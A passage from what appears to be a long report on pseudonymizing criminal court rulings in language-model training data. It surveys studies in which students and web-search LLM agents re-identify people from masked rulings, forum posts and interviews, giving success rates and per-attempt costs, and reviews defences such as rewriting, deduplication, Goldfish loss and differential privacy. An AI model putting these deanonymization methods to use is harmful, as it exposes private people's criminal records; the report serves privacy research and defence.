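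An attempt to identify the people in a decision took 33 minutes and cost €7 on average. A single student typically found 45% of what all the students found together, and four students found 95%, at a total cost of €28. German law counts a ruling as anonymous only if identifying someone takes unreasonable effort, and Deuber and colleagues argue that €7 can't be unreasonable. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court set a lower standard in a 2014 decision that Kettiger quotes. It accepted that research can always identify the people in a case, and held that anonymization is usually good enough if it prevents uninvolved people from discovering them by chance.

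### One person in 7,673 rulings

In a much larger test, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked language models to identify the anonymized person in 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. Only the court knew the answers, so it checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified one person between them, and the other models identified nobody.

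This is weaker evidence about large models than it looks. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, received only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. Each time, it replied that the person did not appear in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's privacy training caused these replies, so GPT-4 may have been able to identify some of the people. It is also unknown how many of the people in the 7,673 rulings anyone could have identified.

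The researchers matched seven rulings to newspaper reports by hand, which gave them cases where they knew who the person was. For each case they gathered roughly 100 related articles, because one article might mention a person's job and another the sentence they received, and only the combination identified the person. They then added 1,000 unrelated articles.

| What the model could use | People identified, out of seven |
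|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | 0 |
| Passages from the articles (GPT-3.5) | 4 |
| Passages from the articles (GPT-4) | 5 |

Giving part of a name counted as a success, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the full name only once. Both models failed on the two cases the researchers themselves had found easiest.

The researchers chose these seven rulings for being identifiable, so five out of seven doesn't estimate the success rate for rulings in general. Even for rulings of that kind, a sample of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 29% and 96%. But the contrast between none and five suggests that the models could do the reasoning and mainly lacked the facts.

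A second experiment supports this. Nyffenegger and colleagues removed the names from 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave the models the first 1,000 characters of each, reworded. GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name for 71% of them. Rewording lowered scores only slightly in the models they compared, so those models were probably recognizing facts as well as phrases. However, people with long Wikipedia biographies are much better known than Marrowby, and most of these models had probably trained on the original articles.

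### Attacks and defences on human rights cases

The Text Anonymization Benchmark uses European Court of Human Rights cases whose original text is available, so the answers are known. Its makers marked by hand everything that could reveal who a person is and labeled each item as either a direct identifier, such as a name, or a quasi-identifier, such as a date or an occupation.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used 127 of these cases to test how much an attacker's background knowledge matters. They had a small language model try to fill in the hidden items using a collection of documents. In one version, the collection held court summaries, legal reports and invented articles about the cases, and in the other it held the original judgments. The ranges below cover the settings they tried.

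| What the attacker could consult | Direct identifiers restored | Quasi-identifiers restored |
|---|---|---|
| General material about the cases | 5–8% | 11–16% |
| The original judgments | 67–82% | 34–55% |

These are shares of hidden items, not of people, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. The attacker's access to the originals made far more difference than any of the technical improvements Charpentier and Lison tested.

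They call access to the originals a worst case, but it is normal for American rulings that the court has published with names, because anyone can open the original on the court's website.

One defence is to make the original judgment harder to find. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) looked for phrases in a masked judgment that occurred in only one of 13,759 cases, since searching for such a phrase would lead to the source. They then had a small language model reword those phrases over repeated passes. This removed about 99.8% of the phrases that pointed to the original, alone or in combination. Asking the same model to reword the whole text left about 60% of the phrases that pointed to the original on their own.

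When Lison and Anderson used software to compare the meaning of each rewritten judgment with that of every text in the collection, the original nearly always ranked as the most similar. To prevent this in the court cases, they had to delete around half of the words. They consider such matching a lesser threat because it requires the full originals, but anyone can get those if they are public.

The method also takes a lot of computing. Rewriting a judgment of about 750 words took 53 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, rewriting the 90 million crime documents in the earlier example corpus would take about 150 processor-years, or 55 days on 1,000 processors. A large laboratory could do this, but every rewrite might change the meaning of a ruling, and the rewritten text would still not be anonymous.

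### Newer models on forum users and interviews

Lermen and colleagues tested whether current models could identify people who write online. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked a model with web search to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly, or 67%, and gave 25 wrong names. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

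In another test, software started from a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find their forum account. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, it found 68% of the people, and 90% of its answers were right. With 89,000 accounts, it still found 55%. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

People were much easier to identify when their posts contained more detail. Lermen and colleagues matched people across two sets of posts by the films they discussed, again requiring 90% of answers to be right. The software found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A long ruling about a defendant's family, work and debts likewise reveals more about who they are than a two-line court report.

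In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) separated what models find by searching from what they already know. They started with people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write 822 invented interviews, in which the people talk about their jobs without giving their names. The five best setups with web search identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified between 15% and 28% without searching.

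Masking names and other entities with Presidio helped only a little. Wen and Li tested it on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. Average accuracy across 12 setups fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one setup still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. The interviews already contained no personal names, so the drop reflects only the masking of organizations, places and similar terms. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered accuracy to 34%, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcript errors.

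More selective rewriting works better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 real interviews that were known to be identifiable. After Presidio had masked them, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40. Their own method uses a model with web search to find the details that identify a person, then rewrites only those passages. It left between zero and seven people identifiable, depending on the attacker and the version of the method.

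### What carries over to court rulings

Most of these results come from people who are unusually easy to find. Wen and Li's subjects had posted links to their own websites, and the forum users in Lermen and colleagues' study had published their real names. The tests of masking included only people whom at least one model had identified. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in a real collection that Anthropic published, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because they had no list of participants to check against.

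Interviews also lead to different kinds of web page than court text does. A scientist who describes a project in an interview has probably published a paper about it under her own name. Marrowby has published nothing about the theft, so a search can find her only through someone else's page, such as the newspaper article or the court's original ruling. In Wen and Li's experiment, the main obstacle was getting the right name to appear in the search results. Once it appeared, models with web search succeeded 91% of the time.

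People in a Swiss ruling are therefore probably harder to identify than those in these interviews, since the court has hidden the private names and newspapers may never have printed them. People in an American ruling whose names only the developer has replaced are much easier to identify, because the original is online in almost the same words and finding it takes no reasoning about the person's life.

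Even so, the newer studies cast doubt on two conclusions that Nyffenegger and colleagues drew in 2023. They concluded that language models cannot identify people in Swiss rulings without extra documents, but they had tested small models and a GPT-4 that would not answer. Three current models named the real people behind some of Wen and Li's invented interviews without searching the web. Nyffenegger and colleagues also concluded that large-scale identification would require considerable resources. At $1 to $4 per attempt, running a search model on all 7,673 rulings would cost about $7,700 to $31,000.

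Their finding that few rulings can be matched to news coverage depends more on newspapers than on models, so it may well still hold. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the Swiss test with current models and web search, again having the court check the answers.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write online under a pseudonym. For someone like Marrowby, that conclusion is fair only if the named ruling or the newspaper article is still on the web.

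### Wrong names

A searcher who picks the wrong person has made a false accusation. In the German experiment, the researchers could check 294 of the answers that students were fairly sure of, and 32 were wrong. Wrong answers become a bigger problem when someone tries to identify people in thousands of rulings, because most rulings have no matching page to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

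precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*A*)

Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right. *π* is the share of texts whose subject can be found. Of those subjects, the attacker names a share *T* correctly and gives a wrong name for a share *F*. *A* is the share of the remaining texts for which the attacker names someone.

Suppose a person can be identified from one ruling in 1,000, and an attacker correctly names half of these people and gives no name for the rest. If the attacker also names someone in 1% of the rulings from which no one can be identified, precision (the share of names that are correct) is only about 5%, or about 20 wrong names for every right one. To reach 90% precision, the attacker would have to name someone in fewer than one in 18,000 of those rulings.

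Current models can limit their answers to likely matches, at least with forum users. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one text in 10,000 had a match, their software would still find 9% of the findable people, and 90% of its answers would be right. An attacker who accepted only likely matches could therefore search a large collection of rulings and pick out some of the few identifiable people, though one who also accepted weak matches would mostly name the wrong people.

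### Can a model connect two documents by itself?

Suppose the pharmacy's website once welcomed "our new assistant Tessa Marrowby, 23". The page mentions no crime, so a pipeline for criminal justice text would not replace her name. The ruling describes a theft by an assistant at the same pharmacy but no longer names her. A model trained on both pages could link her to the theft.

Training adjusts the model to predict each page without comparing the two. This may strengthen one link from Marrowby to the pharmacy and another from the pharmacy to the theft. When somebody asks about Marrowby, the model would have to use both links in turn to connect Marrowby to the theft. This might be easier for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because it can write down the pharmacy's name as an intermediate step.

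The seven Swiss cases come closest to testing this on court text. Nyffenegger and colleagues say that the training data contained enough information to identify all seven people, but no model did so from training alone. GPT-4 made the connection only when given the relevant passages. Evidence from seven cases and 2023 models can't rule out re-identification, especially as GPT-4 had declined to answer in the larger test.

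The newer results without web search show that models can recognize a person from a description, but not that they combine facts from separate documents. Wen and Li built each interview from web pages about one person, and a single biography might have contained the name and all the necessary details. In the Wikipedia experiment, one article linked the name to the facts.

For a person mentioned as rarely as Marrowby, the risk seems small. The model would have to learn both links, and if it had an independent 10% chance of learning each, the chance of learning both would be only 1%. The risk is greater for a widely reported crime. The facts in a ruling about a famous robbery identify the case, and if the pipeline left the robber's name in some news reports, the model could easily have learned it from them. It could then attach private details from the ruling, such as a psychiatric report,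 to that name.

Software that matches texts by meaning can also help the developer find named copies and news reports of the same case in the corpus, so that the pipeline can replace the names in those too. Lison and Anderson used this kind of software to trace a masked judgment back to its original. The search would probably miss the pharmacy's welcome page, which has little in common with a ruling about theft. To break the link between the two, the developer would have to remove the pharmacy's name from the ruling.

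A planted-text test for links between names and crimes could also measure this danger. Researchers would split each invented person's facts between two documents, one with the name and workplace and one with the workplace and the offence. They would then ask the model about the name alone. If it picked the right offence more often than it did for people whose second document the researchers had left out, it must have combined the facts from both documents.

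### A question that contains only a name

Replacing names protects best against the chatbot user. If the pipeline has replaced Marrowby's name in the ruling and every copy of the article, no document links the name to the theft. The model could then make the link only by combining separate documents, and it is doubtful that it can. In the *Hubble* experiment, prompting with a name alone worked poorly even when the planted texts contained the name.

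The same pipeline gives very little protection against the searcher. If the named original is online, replacing the name in a private training corpus changes nothing for someone who already has the ruling. If the developer publishes the corpus, replacement won't stop a determined reader, but it will keep others from coming across Marrowby's name by chance, which is roughly the protection the Swiss court requires.

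A pipeline can therefore fail a re-identification test and still do what the developer needs. Testers might trace every masked American ruling to its original within minutes, while the finished model contains no information about any of the defendants. A pipeline can also pass the test and still let the model learn the names, because a corpus of perfectly anonymized rulings might also include 300 news reports that the selector missed.

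### Testing a pipeline

Unlike the German researchers, a developer who replaces names holds the originals and can check every answer. It could run a "motivated intruder test", giving a few hundred masked documents to testers with ordinary skills who use only public sources. At the German study's rates, four students per document would cost about €8,400 for 300 documents. At the prices Lermen and colleagues report, a model with web search would cost between $300 and $1,200.

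The developer should run the test twice, once with the original pages blocked and once with them available. If the testers can find those pages, success may show only that the pages are online, not that the remaining details identify anyone. Wen and Li took a similar precaution by removing the Reddit forum from their search results. The testers will learn who some of the people are, so they should sign a confidentiality agreement, as the German students did.

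To test whether a chatbot user could identify the people, the developer has to question the finished model. The developer can ask it about a sample of people whose names the pipeline replaced and compare the answers with its answers about similar-sounding invented names. The sample should include people from heavily reported cases, because a random sample would consist mostly of people the model would not have learned about even if their names had been kept.

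Both tests should count wrong identifications as well as correct ones. If "pharmacy assistant, 23" leads several testers to name Marrowby's innocent colleague, the pipeline should replace the age with "in her twenties", even though no tester has identified Marrowby.

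## What is lost when names are replaced

Experiments so far have found that replacing names does little harm to a model's general language ability. The more serious loss is of facts that some users need, and how much is lost depends on whose names the pipeline replaces.

### Training a model without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) ran the most extreme test, reported in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text after software had replaced named entities, including people, places, companies, products, events and laws, with labels such as "PERSON184". The software left numbers and dates unchanged. A name kept its label throughout a document, but "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally got different labels because the software did not try to work out that they meant the same man.

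The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained the longest, on 20 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on practice questions for each test. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | 3B model, ordinary text | 3B model, masked text | 1.7B model, ordinary text | 1.7B model, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
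| Facts, no source given (LAMA) | 40.3 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Questions, no source given (SQuAD) | 39.7 | 1.9 | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| The same kind of questions, with the source | 50.5 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Search-engine questions, with the source (NQ) | 22.1 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.0 | 95.1 |

The masked models could answer almost nothing without a source, but they beat the ordinary models when given one. They also did better when software had to find the source by searching Wikipedia, scoring 44.9% against 35.7% on the search-engine questions. Their advantage was about three points when the search had found the right passage and about eight when it had not. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model which cannot rely on memory learns to rely on the evidence it is given.

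Masking names did not weaken general language skills overall. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with names masked averaged 65.8%, compared with 64.4% for the same model trained without masking. However, the masked model did worse at telling apart the different meanings of a word.

Some of the gains may come from the way the researchers ran the tests. They masked the questions and sources too, and a label such as "PERSON184" shows which words could answer a "who" question. When they had a masked model check claims that kept the real names, its score fell from 93.8% to 89.6%, still higher than any ordinary model's score on that test. They report no such check for questions whose answer is a name, where labels would help most. Some results in the appendix also differ from the main results. On a test of spotting invented answers, the masked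 models score between 61% and 80% in the main results but 55% in the appendix. Differences of a few points are therefore uncertain, but a fall from 40% to 4% is too large to doubt.

Masking the questions affects the memory tests even more, because nobody can say where "PERSON74" comes from, however much they know. The appendix lists the same average score, 2.9%, for questions with real names. If the researchers measured that score separately, the facts really were missing from the weights.

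### What the experiment implies for court text

A pipeline for criminal justice text would replace far less. It would not change the names of places, companies or laws, the unrelated text that makes up most of a corpus, such as recipes and football reports, or what users type. Another part of the experiment, with models of 1.7 billion parameters, tested the effect of masking only some of the entities the software finds.

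| Share of detected mentions masked | Average score without a source | Average score with a source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| Half | 20.9% | 44.5% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 47.3% |
| All | 2.9% | 48.1% |

Masking half the mentions reduced recall by 13 points. If the loss were proportional, masking 1% of mentions would reduce recall by about a quarter of a point, too little for most tests to detect. But masking names only in court text would concentrate nearly all of the loss on one subject, who did what in criminal cases, and a general benchmark could fail to detect it at all.

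Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might differ in models trained on trillions of tokens. Their software also missed 10% to 13% of entity mentions, which they suspect were mostly rare names. The low recall scores show that the models did not learn facts about the well-known subjects that such tests favor, but they are much weaker evidence about people with unusual surnames, like Tessa Marrowby, when the software fails to mask their names.

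A developer also cannot get the same result by masking names late in training. When the researchers further trained an ordinary model on masked text, its recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

### Labels, invented names and blanks

Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing each entity with a random one of the same type. This raised the score on search-engine questions from 35.7% to 38.1%, a much smaller gain than labels produced. The random replacement may have given one person several names within a document, which careful developers would avoid. Still, the result gives no reason to expect surrogate names to produce a better model than labels.

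Medical researchers have compared replacements for longer, because hospitals usually remove names before sharing patients' notes. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) further trained four existing models on about two million notes in which redaction markers made up 6% of the text. They trained copies of the same models on the same notes with invented names, dates and hospitals in place of the markers. They then trained all the models to find personal details in other medical records. Averaged across the types of detail, scores for the two versions differed by less than half a point. Two of the models scored slightly higher with redacted text, and the other two with invented details.

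The difference was easier to see when the models filled in a blank. After "Dr.", the model trained on invented details wrote "Jones", while the one trained on redacted notes wrote an asterisk. A chatbot trained on heavily redacted rulings might likewise put redaction marks in its answers. But these models had at most 561 million parameters, and they fill in missing words instead of writing whole answers. Landes and colleagues also could not measure how much is lost without the real names, because the hospital had already removed them.

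Earlier medical studies had similar results. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) found that training on de-identified notes improved results on three medical tasks but worsened them on two that involved finding personal details. The paper attributes the worse results to training on notes without such details and testing on notes full of invented ones. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) reports that pseudonymized text remained about as useful for training Swedish models with just over 100 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and a diagnosis rarely depends on the patient's name.

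A mismatch can be much more damaging when a model has never trained on labels. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models on questions with the entities masked. GPT-4o mini's score for answering from supplied documents fell from 80% to 32%. Cohen and colleagues found gains, but their models had trained on labels from the start. Deußer and colleagues' masking software was also crude enough to replace "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses.

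The same study gives the best evidence against replacing names with blanks. On a test of reasoning through long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 52% when a uniform redaction marker replaced the entities and 70% when each entity had its own consistent label, which was about the same as with the original text. This supports giving each witness in a trial a separate label.

### Case names in legal work

Lawyers in the United States use the names of precedents as vocabulary. *Miranda v. Arizona* is the Supreme Court decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody, and "Miranda warning" has become an ordinary phrase.

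Exempting famous precedents from name replacement would preserve *Miranda*, but not the names of the many decisions that only specialists know. If a lawyer asks whether "State v. Marrowby" applies to a client who took stock from an employer, a model trained on pseudonymized text might have learned the rule but not the case's name. It might also learn to write "State v. Defendant A" for hundreds of unrelated cases. Case numbers would still distinguish these cases, but nobody has tested how well a model learns precedents by number.

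Legal work doesn't require real names. German lawyers usually cite a decision by court, date and file number, and the "Roe" in *Roe v. Wade* was a pseudonym. It works as a reference because everyone uses the same one. For American and British law, a developer who wants a good legal assistant should be more willing to keep names in case citations than names in the text, with exceptions for children and victims.

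### Misconduct and wrongful convictions

Some facts about courts and police can be seen only when the same name appears in several documents. Suppose a police sergeant, Dale Orrick, testifies in five trials, and five judges find that he lied. After pseudonymization he is "Witness 2" in one ruling and "Witness 4" in another, and a model trained on the rulings cannot connect the findings. A rule that replaces all witnesses' names would protect him along with the pharmacy manager in Marrowby's case. The pipeline should treat police officers who testify about their work as officials, at least when a judge criticizes their conduct.

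Replacing names can also harm people who were wrongly convicted. Suppose the first reports say that a man committed murder, and reports 20 years later say that he didn't. If the pipeline replaces his name in the later reports but misses it in some of the earlier ones, the model trains on the accusation against him without the correction, which would be worse for him than no replacement at all. The pipeline should therefore process all the reports of a case together, and if it can't remove his name from the accusation, it should leave his name in the exoneration. Some exonerated people also campaign publicly about their cases, and replacing their names would work against what they want.

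### History and research on courts

Alfred Dreyfus was an artillery captain with no public role when a French court-martial convicted him of treason in 1894. The campaign to clear him divided France for years, and he published his own account of his imprisonment. A model trained on text that called him "Defendant A" could not explain the period. Old cases are easy to exempt, though, because the people in them are dead. A developer could keep all names from trials held more than 100 years ago, even if the web page is recent. Newer cases are harder to exempt, because people named in a 1980s trial may still be looking for work.

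Researchers who study bias in courts need judges' names for some questions and defendants' names for others. Zambrano could compare individual French judges using pseudonymized rulings because the judges remained identifiable. He chose custody cases, in which French law gives judges unusually wide discretion, so judges may differ less in criminal sentencing. A researcher studying whether judges sentence ethnic minorities more harshly may have to infer ethnicity from defendants' names, which is impossible if labels replace them. Random surrogate names are worse, because the researcher could still run the analysis but would get a meaningless result.

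But these researchers need the rulings, not a chatbot's account of them, and replacing names in a training corpus doesn't alter the court's copy. Replacement harms their work only if the developer publishes the corpus and others use it as research data, or if a country's courts have no usable archive of their own.

Some research works better without names. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019) used anonymized human rights cases to study whether software that predicts rulings was biased towards demographic information instead of the relevant facts. In Wang and Song's experiment, masking names stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in celebrities' occupations from memory. It also raised the model's accuracy in labeling gender from 86% to 100% where pronouns in the text indicated the person's gender.

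### "I don't know" or an invented answer

When names are replaced, a model may not learn who was convicted of what. This does little harm if the model responds that it lacks the information. If it guesses instead, it could report a false conviction where it would otherwise have reported a true one, or wrongly state that someone has a clean record.

The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. In one experiment, Li and Shi showed three leading models pairs of names and asked which they knew more about. In 684 pairs of one invented entity and one familiar to the model, a model chose the invented one only once. When both entities were invented, the models answered in at least 95% of cases that they recognized neither.

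The same models might do worse with a single name. Wang and Song showed newer models one name at a time and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize a specific person for 5% of made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna for about 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20%. Some of those names may belong to real people, since the researchers excluded only the names of fairly well-known people. In Li and Shi's main experiment, with 36 models, about a third of the answers other than "unknown" contained no specific fact that the judging model could confirm. Some of these answers were just vague, but one group of models never answered "unknown" and always wrote a confident biography. Li and Shi invited the models to answer "unknown", which an employer using a chatbot probably wouldn't do.

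Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internal workings of ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of its most likely way to start an answer and its most likely way to start saying "I don't know". On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. The parts of a model that favor answering act in its earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, so the results don't show how often a model invents a criminal record.

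Cohen and colleagues found that training without names made models more cautious. When the models searched for evidence on the search-engine questions, the masked model declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. Given no evidence for or against a claim that Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence, the ordinary model called it false, while the masked model replied that it lacked information. This caution may not carry over to a model trained with names replaced only in court and crime text, because the masked model was trained without any names and Swift's name was also masked in the question.

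Replacing names probably doesn't change the risk that a model will invent an answer about Marrowby, whom it would most likely not have learned about either way. The risk is greater for a famous politician whose biography the model has learned but whose bribery conviction the pipeline has hidden. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that traces some invented answers to faults in the parts of a model that recognize names. If a familiar name makes a model more likely to answer, the model may reply that the politician has no convictions. No study has tested this with selectively hidden facts. A developer could test it by asking the finished model about officials with known convictions and counting how often it answers "I don't know", denies the conviction or names the wrong crime.

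### The case for keeping every name

A criminal court uses the state's power to punish people, and advocates of open justice argue that outsiders can check whether it treats a banker and a shop assistant alike only if they know who the defendants are. Names also let witnesses who read about a trial come forward, and let reporters notice when one officer's evidence keeps failing. Henderson and colleagues warn that too much privacy filtering can also harm other uses of data. They cite the US Census Bureau, whose method of protecting respondents led to errors in redrawing electoral districts.

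Press-freedom advocates can also object to the power this would give AI companies. When a newspaper leaves out a name, it decides for one story, and a competitor can decide differently. A few AI companies would decide for a very large share of everything published about crime, using software that readers can't inspect. People with good lawyers would press to be treated as private individuals. If people increasingly ask a chatbot first, as Li and Shi assume, a fact that the chatbot can't supply could become obscure even though it remains public. According to Henderson and colleagues, German courts have fined people for publicizing expunged criminal records, and these advocates fear that kind of control over true information.

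This argument is strongest against a pipeline that hides every name, and much weaker against one that hides Marrowby's. The court's copy still names her, and reporters can still write about her. The public learns nothing about whether the courts are fair when a chatbot tells her next employer about a fine from 2014.

The usual compromise is to keep the names of public figures. This covers a convicted minister, a celebrity on trial and most people in history books. It also partly answers the objection about power, if the developer publishes the rule and lets outsiders test it. It does not cover private people whose cases matter to the public, such as a man wrongly convicted of murder. To keep their names, the pipeline needs an exception based on the case, which will be harder for software to apply than a list of politicians.

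### People who become public later

Suppose an electrician named Rowan Thackmere is convicted of fraud in 2012 and runs for parliament in 2028. A pipeline run in 2026 would have treated him as a private person and replaced his name.

If voters know about the conviction, campaign reports will mention it and identify him as a candidate. The developer will collect those reports for the next training run and keep his name in them under the exception. It can also reapply the rule to the 2012 text with an updated list of public figures, if it has kept the original. The new model could take months and might come out after the election. Until then, a chatbot that doesn't search the web won't be able to tell voters about his fraud.

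If nobody has noticed the conviction yet, a reporter who asks the chatbot about Thackmere will not learn of it. But a model would probably not have learned his name from one old ruling and a few local articles even if the pipeline had kept it, so the reporter would need the court's archive either way. The exception's failure matters more if his trial was national news in 2012, because a model could then have learned about it from hundreds of articles. For widely reported cases, the developer should check the list of public figures before every training run.

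### Local officials

A list of famous people will not include the treasurer of a small town, but if she steals from the town, its residents have as much reason to know as a country has when its finance minister takes bribes. Li and Shi found that most models fail to identify even gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so fame would be a poor test of which names to keep.

The exception should therefore depend on public office, not fame. The pipeline should keep a defendant's name if the text says that they held a public position and the offence involved it. Software can look for phrases such as "the town's treasurer" or "a serving police officer". A news report will usually contain one, because the office is the reason for the story. An appeal ruling may mention the office only once, so the software has to check the whole document before keeping or replacing the name.

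It will sometimes be unclear whether to replace a name. A school board member may be convicted of drunk driving, which has nothing to do with the office, or a contractor who holds no office may run the water supply that a town depends on. Replacing the name whenever the software is unsure is the safer default for witnesses, but here it would favor officials whose role the text describes badly. A developer could send doubtful cases to human reviewers if the name appears in many documents. For a treasurer with three articles in the local paper, the choice hardly affects what a model learns, and residents will have to rely on the newspaper.

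## Other ways to keep a model from repeating criminal records

Replacing names keeps a model from learning some facts that the public needs, so a developer should check whether another method would protect Tessa Marrowby while losing fewer of those facts. Some methods change how a model is trained, and others change the finished model or filter its answers. Most don't require a name detector.

### Removing duplicates

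Deduplication pipelines often compare short runs of words rather than whole pages, because comparing whole pages would miss copies of an article that differ only in their menus and headlines.

Suppose Marrowby's article contains 300 such runs and each website adds 200 of its own. Two copies then share 300 of their 700 distinct runs, or 43%. Software that merges pages at 75% overlap would keep all 12 copies. If each website added only 40 runs, the overlap would be 79%, and the software would keep one copy. Removing menus and advertisements before comparing pages is safer than lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold could also merge different rulings that quote the same statute at length.

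Deduplication lowers the risk that a model will repeat private people's criminal records, but it doesn't remove that risk in widely reported cases, because even good deduplication keeps separately written reports of the same case. Diluting court text in a larger corpus or placing it early in training also lowers the risk for these people without removing it.

### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss changes which tokens a model learns to predict. The model still reads the whole text, but training ignores its prediction for one token in every *k*, usually one in three or four. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, define it as

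loss = −(1/|*G*|) × Σ *Gᵢ* log *P*(*xᵢ* | all earlier tokens)

where *Gᵢ* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count.

When the model later generates the text, it has to guess the skipped tokens, and one wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time recites a 256-token passage perfectly in 77% of attempts. If it has to guess every third token and gets 95% of those guesses right, that falls to about 1%.

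The method works very well against recitation. After 100 rounds of ordinary training on 100 Wikipedia articles, a model with 7 billion parameters could recite 84 of them, but with the Goldfish loss it could recite none. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method also brought exact repetition close to the level for unfamiliar text in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found no loss of general ability in a model that skipped only 2% of tokens. The Swiss open model Apertus used the method in pretraining, according to *Apertus* (2025). The main drawback is that the model must process more text to learn from the same number of tokens, a third more if training skips one token in four.

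But an employer doesn't need the newspaper's exact wording to learn what Marrowby did. Hans and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the model's continuations were to the original text. The score was 97% after ordinary training, 75% with the Goldfish loss and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. They conclude that a model trained with the Goldfish loss may still leak paraphrases.

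Her article shows another weakness of the Goldfish loss. The software decides whether to skip a token based on the 13 tokens before it, so that repeated passages lose the same tokens each time. In "Tessa Marrowby stole from the pharmacy", the word "stole" comes so early that those 13 tokens include whatever each website prints above the article. Training would therefore skip different tokens in the 12 copies of that sentence, which is the most important one for her privacy. If training skips one token in four, the chance that it skips "stole" in all 12 copies is about one in 17 million. Later passages would still lose the same tokens in every copy, so the Goldfish loss would protect the newspaper's copyright better than Marrowby's privacy.

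### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. Google used it for the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma*. Each adjustment to the model takes four steps:

1. Compute the change that each example calls for.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
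3. Combine the changes from a batch, which for VaultGemma meant about 518,000 examples.
4. Add enough random noise to hide what any single example contributed.

This gives a mathematical guarantee about every possible outcome of training:

*P*(outcome with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(outcome without it) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in 9 billion. Since *e*² is about 7.4, if a model would give an answer one time in 1,000 without Marrowby's ruling, adding her ruling as one training example could raise that to at most about 7.4 times in 1,000.

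However, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A long ruling fills several sequences, and each repeated sequence is counted separately under the guarantee. For 12 copies of an article, the standard calculation multiplies ε by 12, to 24. Since *e*²⁴ is about 26 billion, the guarantee no longer limits anything, so deduplication is still necessary.

In practice, the protection seems stronger than the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those repeated 900 times. They used only five facts at each level of repetition, but a name in a few hundred news reports would probably be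 safe too.

The same noise that would keep a model from learning about Marrowby's fine would also keep it from learning facts that people want, such as a minister's bribery conviction. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues put its usefulness at roughly the level of models from five years earlier.

It also makes more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On AI topics, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for the ordinary model. On science topics, the figures were 40% and 50%. The researchers suggest that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones. They did not test accusations of crime, but a model that invents more is worse for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT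 falsely called a murderer.

### Unlearning

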